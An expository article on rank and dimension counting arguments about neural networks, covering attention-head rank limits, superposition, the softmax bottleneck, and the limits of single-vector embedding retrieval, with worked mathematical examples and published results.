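# Rank and Dimension Counting Arguments Against Proposed Neural Network Algorithms

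## What a counting argument is and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm the network runs. They sometimes reject a proposed algorithm by arguing that the part of the network that would have to run it is too small, which is called a counting argument.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made a counting argument about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. They argued that a single attention head's output varies too little to form the model's whole internal representation of how many characters the current line of text contains, so several heads must build it together.

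The general form is short:

1. Algorithm A needs at least R units of some resource (rank, dimensions, neurons or parameters).
2. This part of the network has fewer than R units.
3. Therefore this part of the network does not run A.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is usually easy to check from the network's architecture, so most disputes concern the first. The first premise, that A needs at least R, covers every possible way of carrying out A, including ways nobody has thought of yet, and any proof of it rests on assumptions about what counts as carrying out A.

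### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token. This vector is the residual stream, and d is its width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, in which each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input and then adds its output back. Widths range from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

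Each layer is either an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer or an attention layer. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It computes many weighted sums of the stream's entries, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, applies a linear map to the results, and adds the output to the stream. Each weighted sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel.

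Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the residual-stream vectors of the tokens that a head can draw on, let $X$ be the $d \times N$ matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let $y$ be the vector of the token now being updated. In the notation of Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, a head has four weight matrices $Q, K, V, O$, each with d rows and r columns, and it adds to the stream the vector

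$$O V^\top X \,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(X^\top K Q^\top y\right).$$

The head first computes a score for each token, $s_i = x_i^\top K Q^\top y$. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Last, the head applies $O V^\top$ to each token and adds up the results using these weights, which gives $\sum_i a_i\, O V^\top x_i$. The four matrices therefore affect the output only through two products. The query-key matrix $K Q^\top$ determines the weights, and the value-output matrix $O V^\top$ determines the output for given weights.

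Both products are $d \times d$ matrices of rank at most r. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, which equals the dimension of the space of its outputs. A matrix that takes in n numbers and has rank q sends an (n − q)-dimensional space of inputs to zero. Amsel and his co-authors point out that most transformers use an r between 64 and 128, while d has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8192 in one of the LLaMA models. With d = 8192 and r = 128, the value-output matrix sends an 8064-dimensional space of inputs to zero. The head cannot copy anything a token stores in that space, and everything it writes lies in a fixed 128-dimensional subspace of the stream.

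These two limits hold for every input, and softmax does not loosen them, but they apply only to a single head. The heads of a layer work independently, and the layer adds up their outputs. Designers usually choose the number of heads H so that rH = d, which gives 64 heads in the example, and their combined output can reach every dimension of the stream. The query-key matrix also limits only the scores before softmax, so a limit on its rank does not pass unchanged to the attention weights.

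### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, meaning the vectors that the network computes on the way to its output. If m features have the values $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and the directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the activation vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_m w_m = W f,$$

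where $W$ is the matrix with the directions as its columns. The features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

The definition of a feature is less settled than this notation suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. The choice affects counting arguments because the number of features, m, depends on the definition. If any function of the input counts as a feature, there are always more features than dimensions, so comparing the two numbers is uninformative.

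Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with d. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the directions must overlap and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The decoder condition excludes networks that crowd directions together and lose the features' values.

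Transformers are designed with more neurons than residual stream dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, as the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues notes, there are 100 times as many neurons in the earlier layers as there are dimensions in the stream, and just as many neurons in the later layers. These neurons can communicate only through the stream. If each neuron needed its own dimension, most of this communication would be impossible, yet these networks plainly work.

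### Three numbers in two dimensions

The smallest example of a counting argument has most of the difficulties of larger ones. A layer must carry three numbers, $f = (f_1, f_2, f_3)$, in two dimensions. Its activations are $Wf$, where $W$ is a matrix with two rows and three columns. The rank of $W$ is at most two, so some nonzero vector $n$ satisfies $Wn = 0$, and the inputs $f$ and $f + n$ produce the same activations. No readout can tell these inputs apart, however much computation it uses, because it receives the same two numbers in both cases. This proves that a linear map into two dimensions cannot carry three arbitrary numbers.

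It depends on the word "arbitrary". Two inputs collide exactly when their difference is a vector that $W$ sends to zero, so recovery is possible on any set of inputs that contains no such pair. Shi and colleagues use three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that also turns up in trained toy models. The three vectors add up to zero. The vectors that $W$ sends to zero are therefore the multiples of (1, 1, 1) and no others, and whether recovery works depends on what the inputs are allowed to be:

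| Inputs allowed | Is exact recovery possible? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Any three numbers | No | (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) give the same activations |
| At most two nonzero, either sign | No | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activations |
| At most two nonzero, none negative | Yes | Compute $\tfrac{2}{3}W^\top h$ and subtract its smallest entry from all three |
| At most one nonzero, either sign | Yes | Compute $W^\top h$, keep the entry of largest absolute value, set the others to zero |
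| At most one nonzero, none negative | Yes | Compute $W^\top h$ and replace negative entries by zero |

A network can compute the readout in the last row using ReLU, a common neuron function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first number is active, with value t, then $W^\top h = (t, -t/2, -t/2)$, and ReLU returns exactly (t, 0, 0).

A purely linear readout fails even in this easiest case. Applying $W$ and then a linear readout is the same as multiplying by a 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most two, but recovering each number exactly requires the identity matrix, which has rank three. On the input (1, 0, 0) and its two counterparts, a linear readout can at best come within 1/3 of the right value in every position. For (1, 0, 0), it returns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the numbers are only ever zero or one, a cutoff at 1/2 turns this output into the right answer.

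### What to ask of a bound

The example's conclusion differs for each combination of inputs, readout and permitted error, as do the conclusions of the published theorems. A reader needs the answers to five questions before using a bound to rule out anything in a trained network.

- Does the bound forbid exact computation only, or approximation as well? Identifying one active feature among three takes rank three if the linear readout must be exact and rank two if an error of 1/3 is acceptable. Approximate rank, the lowest rank of any matrix within a stated error of the target, and sign rank, the lowest rank that keeps the signs right, measure what is left of a requirement once some error is allowed.

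- Does it cover every input, or typical ones? Put two yes-or-no features into a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. When both are on they cancel, and no readout can recover that case. If each is on independently in one input out of a hundred, the cancellation happens once in ten thousand inputs.

- Which readout does it assume? In the same two-feature example a ReLU readout makes no error apart from that cancellation. The best linear readout, as Shi and his co-authors calculate, accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested the layer with a linear probe alone could wrongly conclude that it had lost half the information.

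- Does it concern one function or a whole class? Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network architecture needs a certain number of parameters if suitable settings of those parameters are to produce every member of a large family of logical functions. As the survey by Shi and his co-authors stresses, the proof does not constrain any single member of the family, and a specialised function can have a much smaller implementation. A trained network has one setting of its weights and computes one function.

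- Does it apply to one component or to the whole network? Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the present token and copy what came after it, developed only in models with at least two attention layers when Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers in 2021. The second-layer head relies on what a first-layer head has already written to the stream. An analysis of either head by itself would miss the algorithm.

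Two bounds on attention show how much the answers can differ. Amsel and colleagues study the task of returning whichever of two candidate vectors is closer to a query vector. They prove that a single layer of rank-r heads has an average squared error of at least ε unless it has very many heads, roughly $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ ignoring constants. This result is strong on several of the five counts. It rules out approximate solutions, and it bounds the average error rather than just the worst case. It covers any number of heads below the threshold, and each head can set its weights by any rule that depends on the candidates only through r linear measurements of them. However, the theorem covers only one layer and assumes that the candidates are random perpendicular vectors, which tokens of real text are not. The same paper shows that with a second, nonlinear layer, far fewer heads can approximate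 the task when there are few candidates.

The second bound is an earlier one that Amsel and his co-authors compare with their own. It shows that a layer cannot represent a particular function of N tokens exactly unless rHp > N, where p is the number of bits of precision. With r = 128, H = 64 and p = 16, rHp is 131,072, so the bound rules out nothing for texts shorter than 131,072 tokens, even if the network has to be exact. A citation to "a lower bound on low-rank attention" could refer to either of these results, and they support very different conclusions about a given model.

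### Functions and algorithms

A function is a relation between inputs and outputs, and an algorithm is a way of computing it. One function usually has many algorithms. If no setting of a component's weights computes a function, the component cannot run any algorithm for that function. But ruling out one algorithm does not rule out the function, because a component too small for that algorithm may be large enough for another that gives the same outputs.

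The three directions in the plane illustrate this. Suppose the task is to say which of three arbitrary numbers is the largest. One algorithm recovers all three numbers and compares them, but two dimensions are too few for that. However, the map $W$ loses only a constant added to all three numbers, since it sends (1, 1, 1) to zero, and it preserves the differences between them. The largest entry of $W^\top h$ is therefore always in the same position as the largest of the original numbers. The counting argument correctly rules out the algorithm that recovers all three numbers, but the function can still be computed from two dimensions. An attention head is similar, because softmax also gives the same weights when a constant is added to every score. Two dimensions are therefore enough to determine a head's exact attention weights over three tokens.

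Many counting arguments go wrong here. Somebody describes an algorithm in its most natural form, with one dimension for each quantity it handles, and adds up the dimensions. The total is the number of dimensions that particular implementation uses. It can serve as R in the first premise only if there is a proof that no other implementation uses fewer.

The argument also supports a different conclusion when the network is known to perform the task. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. A bound on one of its attention heads therefore cannot show that the model is unable to keep track of the line's length. If the bound is correct, either other components contribute to the task or one of the bound's premises is false of this model. The false premise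 may be the precision the task was supposed to need, the range of inputs, or the assumption that nothing outside the attention heads contributes. Deciding between these possibilities requires measurements on the network, such as removing a component and checking whether the model still predicts the breaks.

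## How the permitted error changes the rank a task needs

Telling a million items apart takes rank 1,000,000 or rank 2, depending on the standard of success. Given item i, a component must score every item j, ideally giving 1 when j is i and 0 otherwise. For n items, these ideal scores form the n × n identity matrix.

Suppose the component compares items through r numbers apiece. It has a vector $u_i$ of length r for the item it is looking for and a vector $v_j$ for each candidate, and its score is the inner product $u_i^\top v_j$. An attention head scores tokens in this way, and the output layer of a language model scores possible next tokens in the same way. The matrix of all the scores then has rank at most r, and every matrix of rank r arises from some choice of vectors. How small r can be depends on the standard:

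| Standard of success | Rank needed for n items | Rank for a million items |
|---|---|---|
| Every score exact | n | 1,000,000 |
| Half the squared error of an all-zero matrix | n/2 | 500,000 |
| Ones exact, every zero within ε | About log n / ε² | Between 144 and 5,527 for ε = 0.1 |
| Positive score for the right item, negative for the rest | 3 | 3 |
| Highest score for the right item | 2 | 2 |

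### Exact scores and squared error

The rows of the identity matrix are linearly independent, so exact scores need rank n.

Eckart and Young showed in 1936 how closely a matrix of lower rank can approximate a given matrix when error is measured as the sum of squared differences between their entries. Every matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The best approximation of rank q keeps the q largest singular values and sets the others to zero, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of those it drops. Many matrices have a few large singular values and many small ones, so a low-rank matrix can approximate them with little error. The singular values of the n × n identity matrix all equal 1. Any approximation of rank q therefore has a squared error of at least n − q, and each reduction of the rank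 by one adds 1 to this minimum.

A low-rank component can identify every item correctly and still have a large error by this standard. For a million items, rank 5,527 is enough to identify every one, but any matrix of that rank must leave at least 99.4% of the error that an all-zero matrix would leave.

### A small error in every entry

Approximate rank replaces the total error with a limit on each entry. The key result is from Johnson and Lindenstrauss, who proved in 1984 that a linear map into roughly log n / ε² dimensions can preserve the squared lengths of n given vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε, however many dimensions the vectors started with. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in its proofs where 32 log n / ε² dimensions are enough.

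For telling items apart, coin tosses give a direct proof with a better constant. Give each item a vector of r entries, each $+1/\sqrt r$ or $-1/\sqrt r$ according to a coin toss, and use the same vector for $u_i$ and $v_i$. The inner product of a vector with itself is exactly 1. The inner product of two different vectors is the average of r random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, its absolute value reaches ε with probability at most $2e^{-r\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much falls below one when

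$$r > \frac{2\ln\big(n(n-1)\big)}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Then some outcome of the coin tosses has no bad pair. For a million items and ε = 0.1, this gives r = 5,527.

This matrix has a squared error of about 181 per row, because each row has almost a million small off-diagonal entries. An all-zero matrix has an error of only 1 per row. Dividing every score by 182 reduces the error to 0.995 per row, almost exactly the minimum possible at this rank by the Eckart–Young theorem. The division changes neither the rank nor the order of the scores, so the right item still comes first in every row, but a researcher who judged the component by its squared error would conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

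How much further could the rank fall? Alon proved in 2009 that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss figure is nearly the best possible. If the diagonal entries of an n × n matrix are at least 1/2 and all the others are at most ε in absolute value, its rank is at least

$$c\,\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

for some fixed constant c, provided that ε lies between $1/(2\sqrt n)$ and 1/4. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant and the factor log(1/ε).

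The proof has two steps. The first uses the fact that the square of a matrix's trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix with ones on the diagonal and errors of at most ε elsewhere, this gives

$$\text{rank} \ge \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a million items and ε = 0.1, the bound is only 100. The second step improves it by cubing every entry, which leaves the ones unchanged and shrinks the errors to at most 0.001. The cube of an inner product of two vectors with r coordinates is an inner product of two longer vectors, which list all products of three coordinates. There are r(r + 1)(r + 2)/6 such products, so the cubed matrix has at most that rank. The first step shows that its rank is at least 500,000, so r must be at least 144. Choosing the best power for each n and ε gives Alon's formula.

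The saving appears only when the items greatly outnumber $1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 items and an error of 0.1, the random construction needs 1,841 dimensions, which makes it useless because 100 are enough for exact scores. The trace bound shows that every construction needs at least 51, so a head of rank 40 cannot separate 100 items to within 0.1. It cannot separate a million items to within 0.1 either, but the fact that exact scores would need a rank of a million does not prove this.

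These figures are for one item at a time, and interference raises the width needed when several features are active together.

### Getting only the order or the signs right

Many components need only a correct decision. If n items are equally spaced around the unit circle, item i has the vector $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ with $\theta_i = 2\pi i/n$. The score of item j for item i is $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, which is largest when $j = i$. Two dimensions are therefore enough to rank the right item first for any n.

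Sign rank requires slightly more: a positive score for the right item and a negative score for every other item. Subtracting a cutoff c between $\cos(2\pi/n)$ and 1 from every score gives these signs. A third coordinate, equal to 1 in every candidate's vector and −c in every vector $u_i$, does this subtraction, so the sign rank is at most 3. A theorem of Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, which Bangachev and his co-authors restate, shows that it is exactly 3 for four or more items.

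Sign rank is also the limit of approximate rank as the permitted error approaches 1/2. Multiplying the three-dimensional scores by a tiny number and adding 1/2 to each makes every entry just above 1/2 where the identity has a one and just below 1/2 where it has a zero. Each error is then less than 1/2, and the rank is still three. This does not contradict Alon's theorem, which covers only errors below 1/4.

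The low rank has a price in margin, the gap between the score of the right item and the nearest wrong one. On the circle the gap is

$$1-\cos(2\pi/n) \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}.$$

The gap is about 0.002 for 100 items and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a million. More dimensions allow a larger gap. Spreading 100 items over a sphere in three dimensions raises it to roughly 0.07, and in 99 dimensions the items can be placed at equal angles to one another, with a gap of 1.01.

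A gap of 0.002 gives the right answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding can erase it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9961. With 101 items on the circle, a neighbour's score of 0.99807 rounds up to 1 and ties with the right answer, even if every step before the final rounding was exact. Softmax also turns so small a gap into a confident choice only if the scores are first multiplied by a factor in the thousands. A proof that the sign rank is low therefore refutes the claim that the task is impossible at that rank, but doesn't show whether a network could do it at the precision it has.

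### Tasks whose sign rank is high

The identity matrix is an easy case, because each row has only one positive entry. Forster proved in 2002 that some sign matrices have a high sign rank. For a matrix M with N rows and n columns whose entries are all +1 or −1,

$$\text{sign rank}(M) \ge \frac{\sqrt{Nn}}{\lVert M\rVert},$$

where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value. The bound is weak for telling items apart. The matrix with +1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest singular value of n − 2, so for large n Forster's theorem says only that the rank exceeds 1.

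This lower bound on sign rank is strong for Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. All singular values of an n × n Hadamard matrix equal $\sqrt n$, so its sign rank is at least $\sqrt n$. One such matrix has a row and a column for each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Its entry for a pair of strings is +1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is even, and −1 if it is odd. A component that decides this by the sign of an inner product needs at least 1,024 dimensions, while deciding whether two strings are identical takes only three.

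Adding dimensions does not allow a large margin here either. Bangachev and his co-authors state a spectral bound which implies that no set of unit vectors, in any dimension, can give every pair a score more than $1/\sqrt n$ on the correct side of zero. For the 20-bit strings, this limit is about 0.001.

Forster's bound holds under any error that preserves the signs, so it is a much better premise for a counting argument than exact rank. Hadamard matrices are not rare exceptions either, since Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that most n × n sign matrices have a sign rank proportional to n. But the theorem excludes only components that combine the two strings through an inner product, and it requires the right answer on all of the roughly one trillion pairs. Twenty numbers describe each string completely, and a nonlinear network that receives both strings can compute the answer from those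 40 numbers.

### The output layer of a language model

A language model's last step makes it possible to compare these standards in working systems. The model multiplies its final activation vector h, which has d entries, by an output matrix that holds one vector $w_t$ for each token t in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\log p_t = w_t^\top h - \log\sum_s e^{w_s^\top h}.$$

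The log-probabilities for many texts form a matrix with one row per text and one column per token. The first term contributes rank at most d. The second is the same for every token in a row, so it adds at most one. The rank is therefore at most d + 1, however many texts and tokens there are. For a model of width 4,096 with 100,000 tokens, the log-probabilities satisfy at least 95,903 independent linear constraints, which are the same for every text.

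Yang and colleagues called this the softmax bottleneck in 2017. They argued that the true log-probabilities of natural language have a much higher rank than d + 1, and that a model with one softmax therefore cannot represent them, however good its earlier layers are. They proposed averaging the outputs of several softmaxes, because the logarithm of an average does not obey the rank bound. This improved predictions on two standard benchmarks of the time.

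The bottleneck is a valid counting argument about exact log-probabilities. Whether it hurts a model depends on the size of the error it causes, because the training loss is nearly as low for a close prediction as for an exact one. Predicting a single token with near certainty is easy at any realistic width. The coin-toss construction can give 100,000 tokens output vectors in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.107, so a large enough activation vector along one of them gives that token nearly all the probability. It is harder to spread probability over many tokens in arbitrary proportions, because the proportions in one text restrict those available in others.

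The exact bound still holds in deployed models, and so precisely that outsiders have used it to measure their widths. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues sent many prompts to OpenAI's API, reconstructed the vectors of logits from the limited information it returned, and counted the singular values of the resulting matrix that stood above rounding noise. That count is the model's width. They found widths of 1,024 for a model called ada and 2,048 for one called babbage, and for less than $20 they recovered each model's output matrix up to an unknown linear transformation. Finlayson and colleagues used the same constraint that year to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. A language model can therefore work well even when a rank bound holds exactly for it.

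The weaker standard concerns only which token can have the largest logit. A token can never have the largest logit if its output vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' output vectors, with positive weights. For every activation vector, its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A low width makes such cases possible but does not force them. If the output vectors are distinct points on a circle, none is an average of the others, so every token can have the largest logit even in two dimensions.

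In 2022, Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public language and translation models for these tokens. They found some in 13 models, but the tokens were so rare in text that they were unlikely to matter. Comparing the number of dimensions with the number of tokens can't show whether a model has the defect, so the researchers had to test the trained vectors.

### Retrieving documents with single vectors

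Search systems have the same structure on a larger scale. An embedding model turns each document and query into a vector, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the dimension of these vectors limits which sets of documents a system can return. Their argument is a prominent recent test of how much a rank bound can explain.

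They first framed it in terms of the sign rank of a matrix with one row per query and one column per document, with +1 where the document is relevant to the query and −1 where it is not. The smallest dimension in which vectors can rank each query's relevant documents above its irrelevant ones is either this sign rank or one less.

This bound turns out to be small even for the hardest case, in which every set of k documents is the right answer to some query. Give document j its own number $t_j$ and the vector $(t_j, t_j^2, \dots, t_j^{2k})$. For a set S of k relevant documents, consider the polynomial

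$$-\prod_{i\in S}(t-t_i)^2.$$

The polynomial is zero at the relevant documents and negative at all the others. It has degree 2k, so its coefficients, without the constant term, form a query vector of length 2k. Leaving out the constant term shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Hence 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents from a collection of any size, and four are enough for any pair. This result is stated in the title of Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*.

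The margin is again the problem. Bangachev and his co-authors analysed a construction of this kind with 2k + 1 dimensions, and the margin they could guarantee shrinks like $(2n)^{-2k}$. For pairs among 100 documents (k = 2, n = 100), the guaranteed margin is less than one part in a billion.

Weller and his co-authors therefore moved the sign-rank result to an appendix and put a bound with a margin in its place. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that every set of k documents has a query whose relevant documents outscore the rest by at least 2γ. Then the dimension d satisfies

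$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

The proof counts how many query vectors fit on a sphere. Suppose S and T are different sets, document i belongs only to S, and document j belongs only to T. The query for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T scores j above i by at least 2γ, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap. They all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes gives the bound.

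With a gap of 0.2, which the paper describes as roughly standard in practice, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of ten and 3,296 for all sets of a thousand. A hundred billion documents need at least 8,098 dimensions for all sets of a thousand, about twice the width of the largest embeddings in research use.

The largest of these figures are less informative than they look. Wang and colleagues calculated the largest gap that unit vectors can achieve for all sets of k documents, in any number of dimensions. For large collections it is about $1/\sqrt k$, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible once k exceeds 25, and the largest possible gap for sets of a thousand is about 0.03. The figure of 8,098 dimensions is a correct lower bound, but no number of dimensions can achieve the required gap.

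Bangachev and his co-authors showed that, up to a constant factor, k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to get close to the best possible margin for all sets of k among n documents. The logarithm comes from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, and it explains how vectors with about a thousand entries can work for collections of billions. Part of the original worry remains, however. For sets of a thousand among a hundred billion documents, k log(n/k) is about 18,000, so a system that had to be able to return every such set with a good margin might well need more dimensions than current systems have.

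Real systems need to return far fewer sets. Weller and his co-authors give the example of QUEST, a search benchmark with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query. It has 3,357 queries, but there are about $7\times10^{91}$ possible sets of 20. They take this as a sign that benchmarks hide the problem, since users could combine conditions in any way. However, the theorem covers only systems that can return every set, and people have no use for most sets.

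#### The experiment with free vectors

To find what dimension training needs in practice, Weller and his co-authors trained the vectors directly, without a language model. They created n document vectors and one query vector for each pair of documents, and trained them all on the same queries they would test. They raised n until training could no longer get every query right. This breaking point was 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 36 in 10, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fitted these points closely. Extrapolating the curve far beyond the data gives a breaking point of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

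They presented this as the best case for any embedding model, reasoning that a real model cannot succeed where free vectors fail. But the polynomial construction shows that suitable vectors in four dimensions exist for any number of documents. The training failed to find them, so the breaking points depend on the training method as well as the dimension.

The number of dimensions needed for training to succeed depends heavily on the loss function. Weller and his co-authors used InfoNCE, which applies softmax to the scores and rewards a high share for the relevant documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. Training then succeeded in about five dimensions, almost regardless of n, and reached larger margins than with InfoNCE. Weller and his co-authors acknowledge the difference in an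 appendix, but point out that developers of text embeddings rarely use sigmoid losses because they have performed worse. That may be a good reason to expect trouble training embeddings in practice, but it doesn't imply a bound on rank.

#### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and his co-authors also built LIMIT, a dataset meant to express the theoretical limit in plain language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, with exactly two people matching each query. These people all come from a group of 46, which is just large enough to form more than 1,000 different pairs. A smaller version contains only the documents for those 46 people.

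The results were poor for every model that uses one vector per text. Recall is the percentage of relevant documents that appear among those returned:

| Model | Dimensions | Recall in the top 2 of 46 | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
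| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 97.8 | 93.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

Weller and his co-authors conclude that dimension limits single-vector models, and scores rise when a model keeps more of its dimensions. But shortening the vectors of a model that was not trained for it also damages them in other ways, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of dimension. Among models with 4,096 dimensions, recall on the small version ranges from 19% to 54%, and Snowflake's model, which has a quarter as many dimensions as Qwen3's, does as well.

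The bounds are far below the models' widths. Every query in LIMIT has two relevant documents, so four dimensions are enough in theory. Even the free vectors trained with InfoNCE handled the 46 documents in 12 dimensions, which Weller and his co-authors take as a sign of other weaknesses in the models. When they fine-tuned an embedding model on the test queries, its recall in the top two rose to 85.5% with only 32 dimensions. Fine-tuning on similar queries about other things raised recall in the top ten to no more than 2.8%, even with 1,024 dimensions. The models could store the right answers but did not learn a rule that worked on new queries.

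Part of the difficulty is matching words. When Weller and his co-authors replaced the things people like with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25's near-perfect result on the original therefore depends largely on queries and documents using identical words, as well as on the very long vectors that word matching implicitly uses.

#### Replies to the dimension argument

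S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) objected in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT, since 2k + 1 dimensions suffice. The most direct measurement is in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026). They kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each query, using a method that looks for a direction in which all relevant documents outscore the others. They did this for 20 datasets, including LIMIT, and two models, with 768 and 2,560 dimensions.

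On nearly all the datasets, some vectors would have retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The main exception had a median of 529 relevant documents per query. The vectors that the models produced for new queries rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. On LIMIT, the larger model answered all its training queries perfectly after fine-tuning, but retrieved 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries. A fine-tuned model with one vector per token retrieved 99.8% for the same new queries.

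This search uses the right answer to choose a separate vector for each query, which no real model can do. Its success still shows that the dimension was large enough, since the search would otherwise have failed too. Wikum and his co-authors caution that their gap depends partly on how they fine-tuned the models. They also prove that learning can be the obstacle in principle, by constructing a retrieval task that a small network can perform perfectly but that a learner with access only to averages over the training data needs exponentially many measurements to learn. The task is artificial, and an algorithm that uses the individual examples solves it quickly.

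Single vectors are still not sufficient for every retrieval task. LIMIT is easy in theory because only two documents are relevant to each query. When many are relevant, the sign rank can be much higher, as it is for Hadamard matrices. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs an explicit family of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large just to rank the relevant documents first, whereas several vectors per text need only polynomial size. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly and improved only marginally with fine-tuning, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

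## What a nonlinearity does to rank and to dimension

A bound on the rank of a table of scores no longer applies once a nonlinearity acts on the scores. For n items spaced evenly on a circle, the table of scores minus a suitable cutoff has rank three, and its only positive entries are those that match an item with itself. Applying ReLU and multiplying by a constant gives the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. For a million items, the constant must be at least 5 × 10¹⁰ because the positive scores are so close to zero.

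*An Accelerated Alternating Partial Bregman Algorithm for ReLU-based Matrix Decomposition* (2025) builds on Saul's proposal to describe a sparse matrix M as max(0, X), where X has low rank. A zero in M only requires the corresponding entry of X to be non-positive, so if M has many zeros, many entries of X are almost free.

### How much rank a nonlinearity can add

The input can be even smaller than three dimensions. Let x be a whole number from 1 to n, and let a layer have n neurons, of which the j-th computes ReLU(x − j + 1). Before ReLU, the table with a row for each x and a column for each neuron has rank two, since every entry is a number that depends on the row plus a number that depends on the column. After ReLU, the table for n = 4 is

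$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\3&2&1&0\\4&3&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries above the diagonal are zero and those on it are 1, so the rows are linearly independent and the rank is n. A linear readout of these neurons can compute any function of x. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-j+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-j-1)$$

equals 1 when x = j and 0 for every other whole number. A researcher who assumed that n linearly independent outputs need n input dimensions would be wrong by a factor of n.

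Rounding does little harm here. The entries are whole numbers, which bfloat16 stores exactly up to 256 and the usual 32-bit format up to about 16 million. No singular value of the table is below 1/4, however large n is. But for large n the two largest singular values account for 99.5% of the sum of squared entries, so a rank-two table can approximate this one with a squared error of only about 0.5% of that sum.

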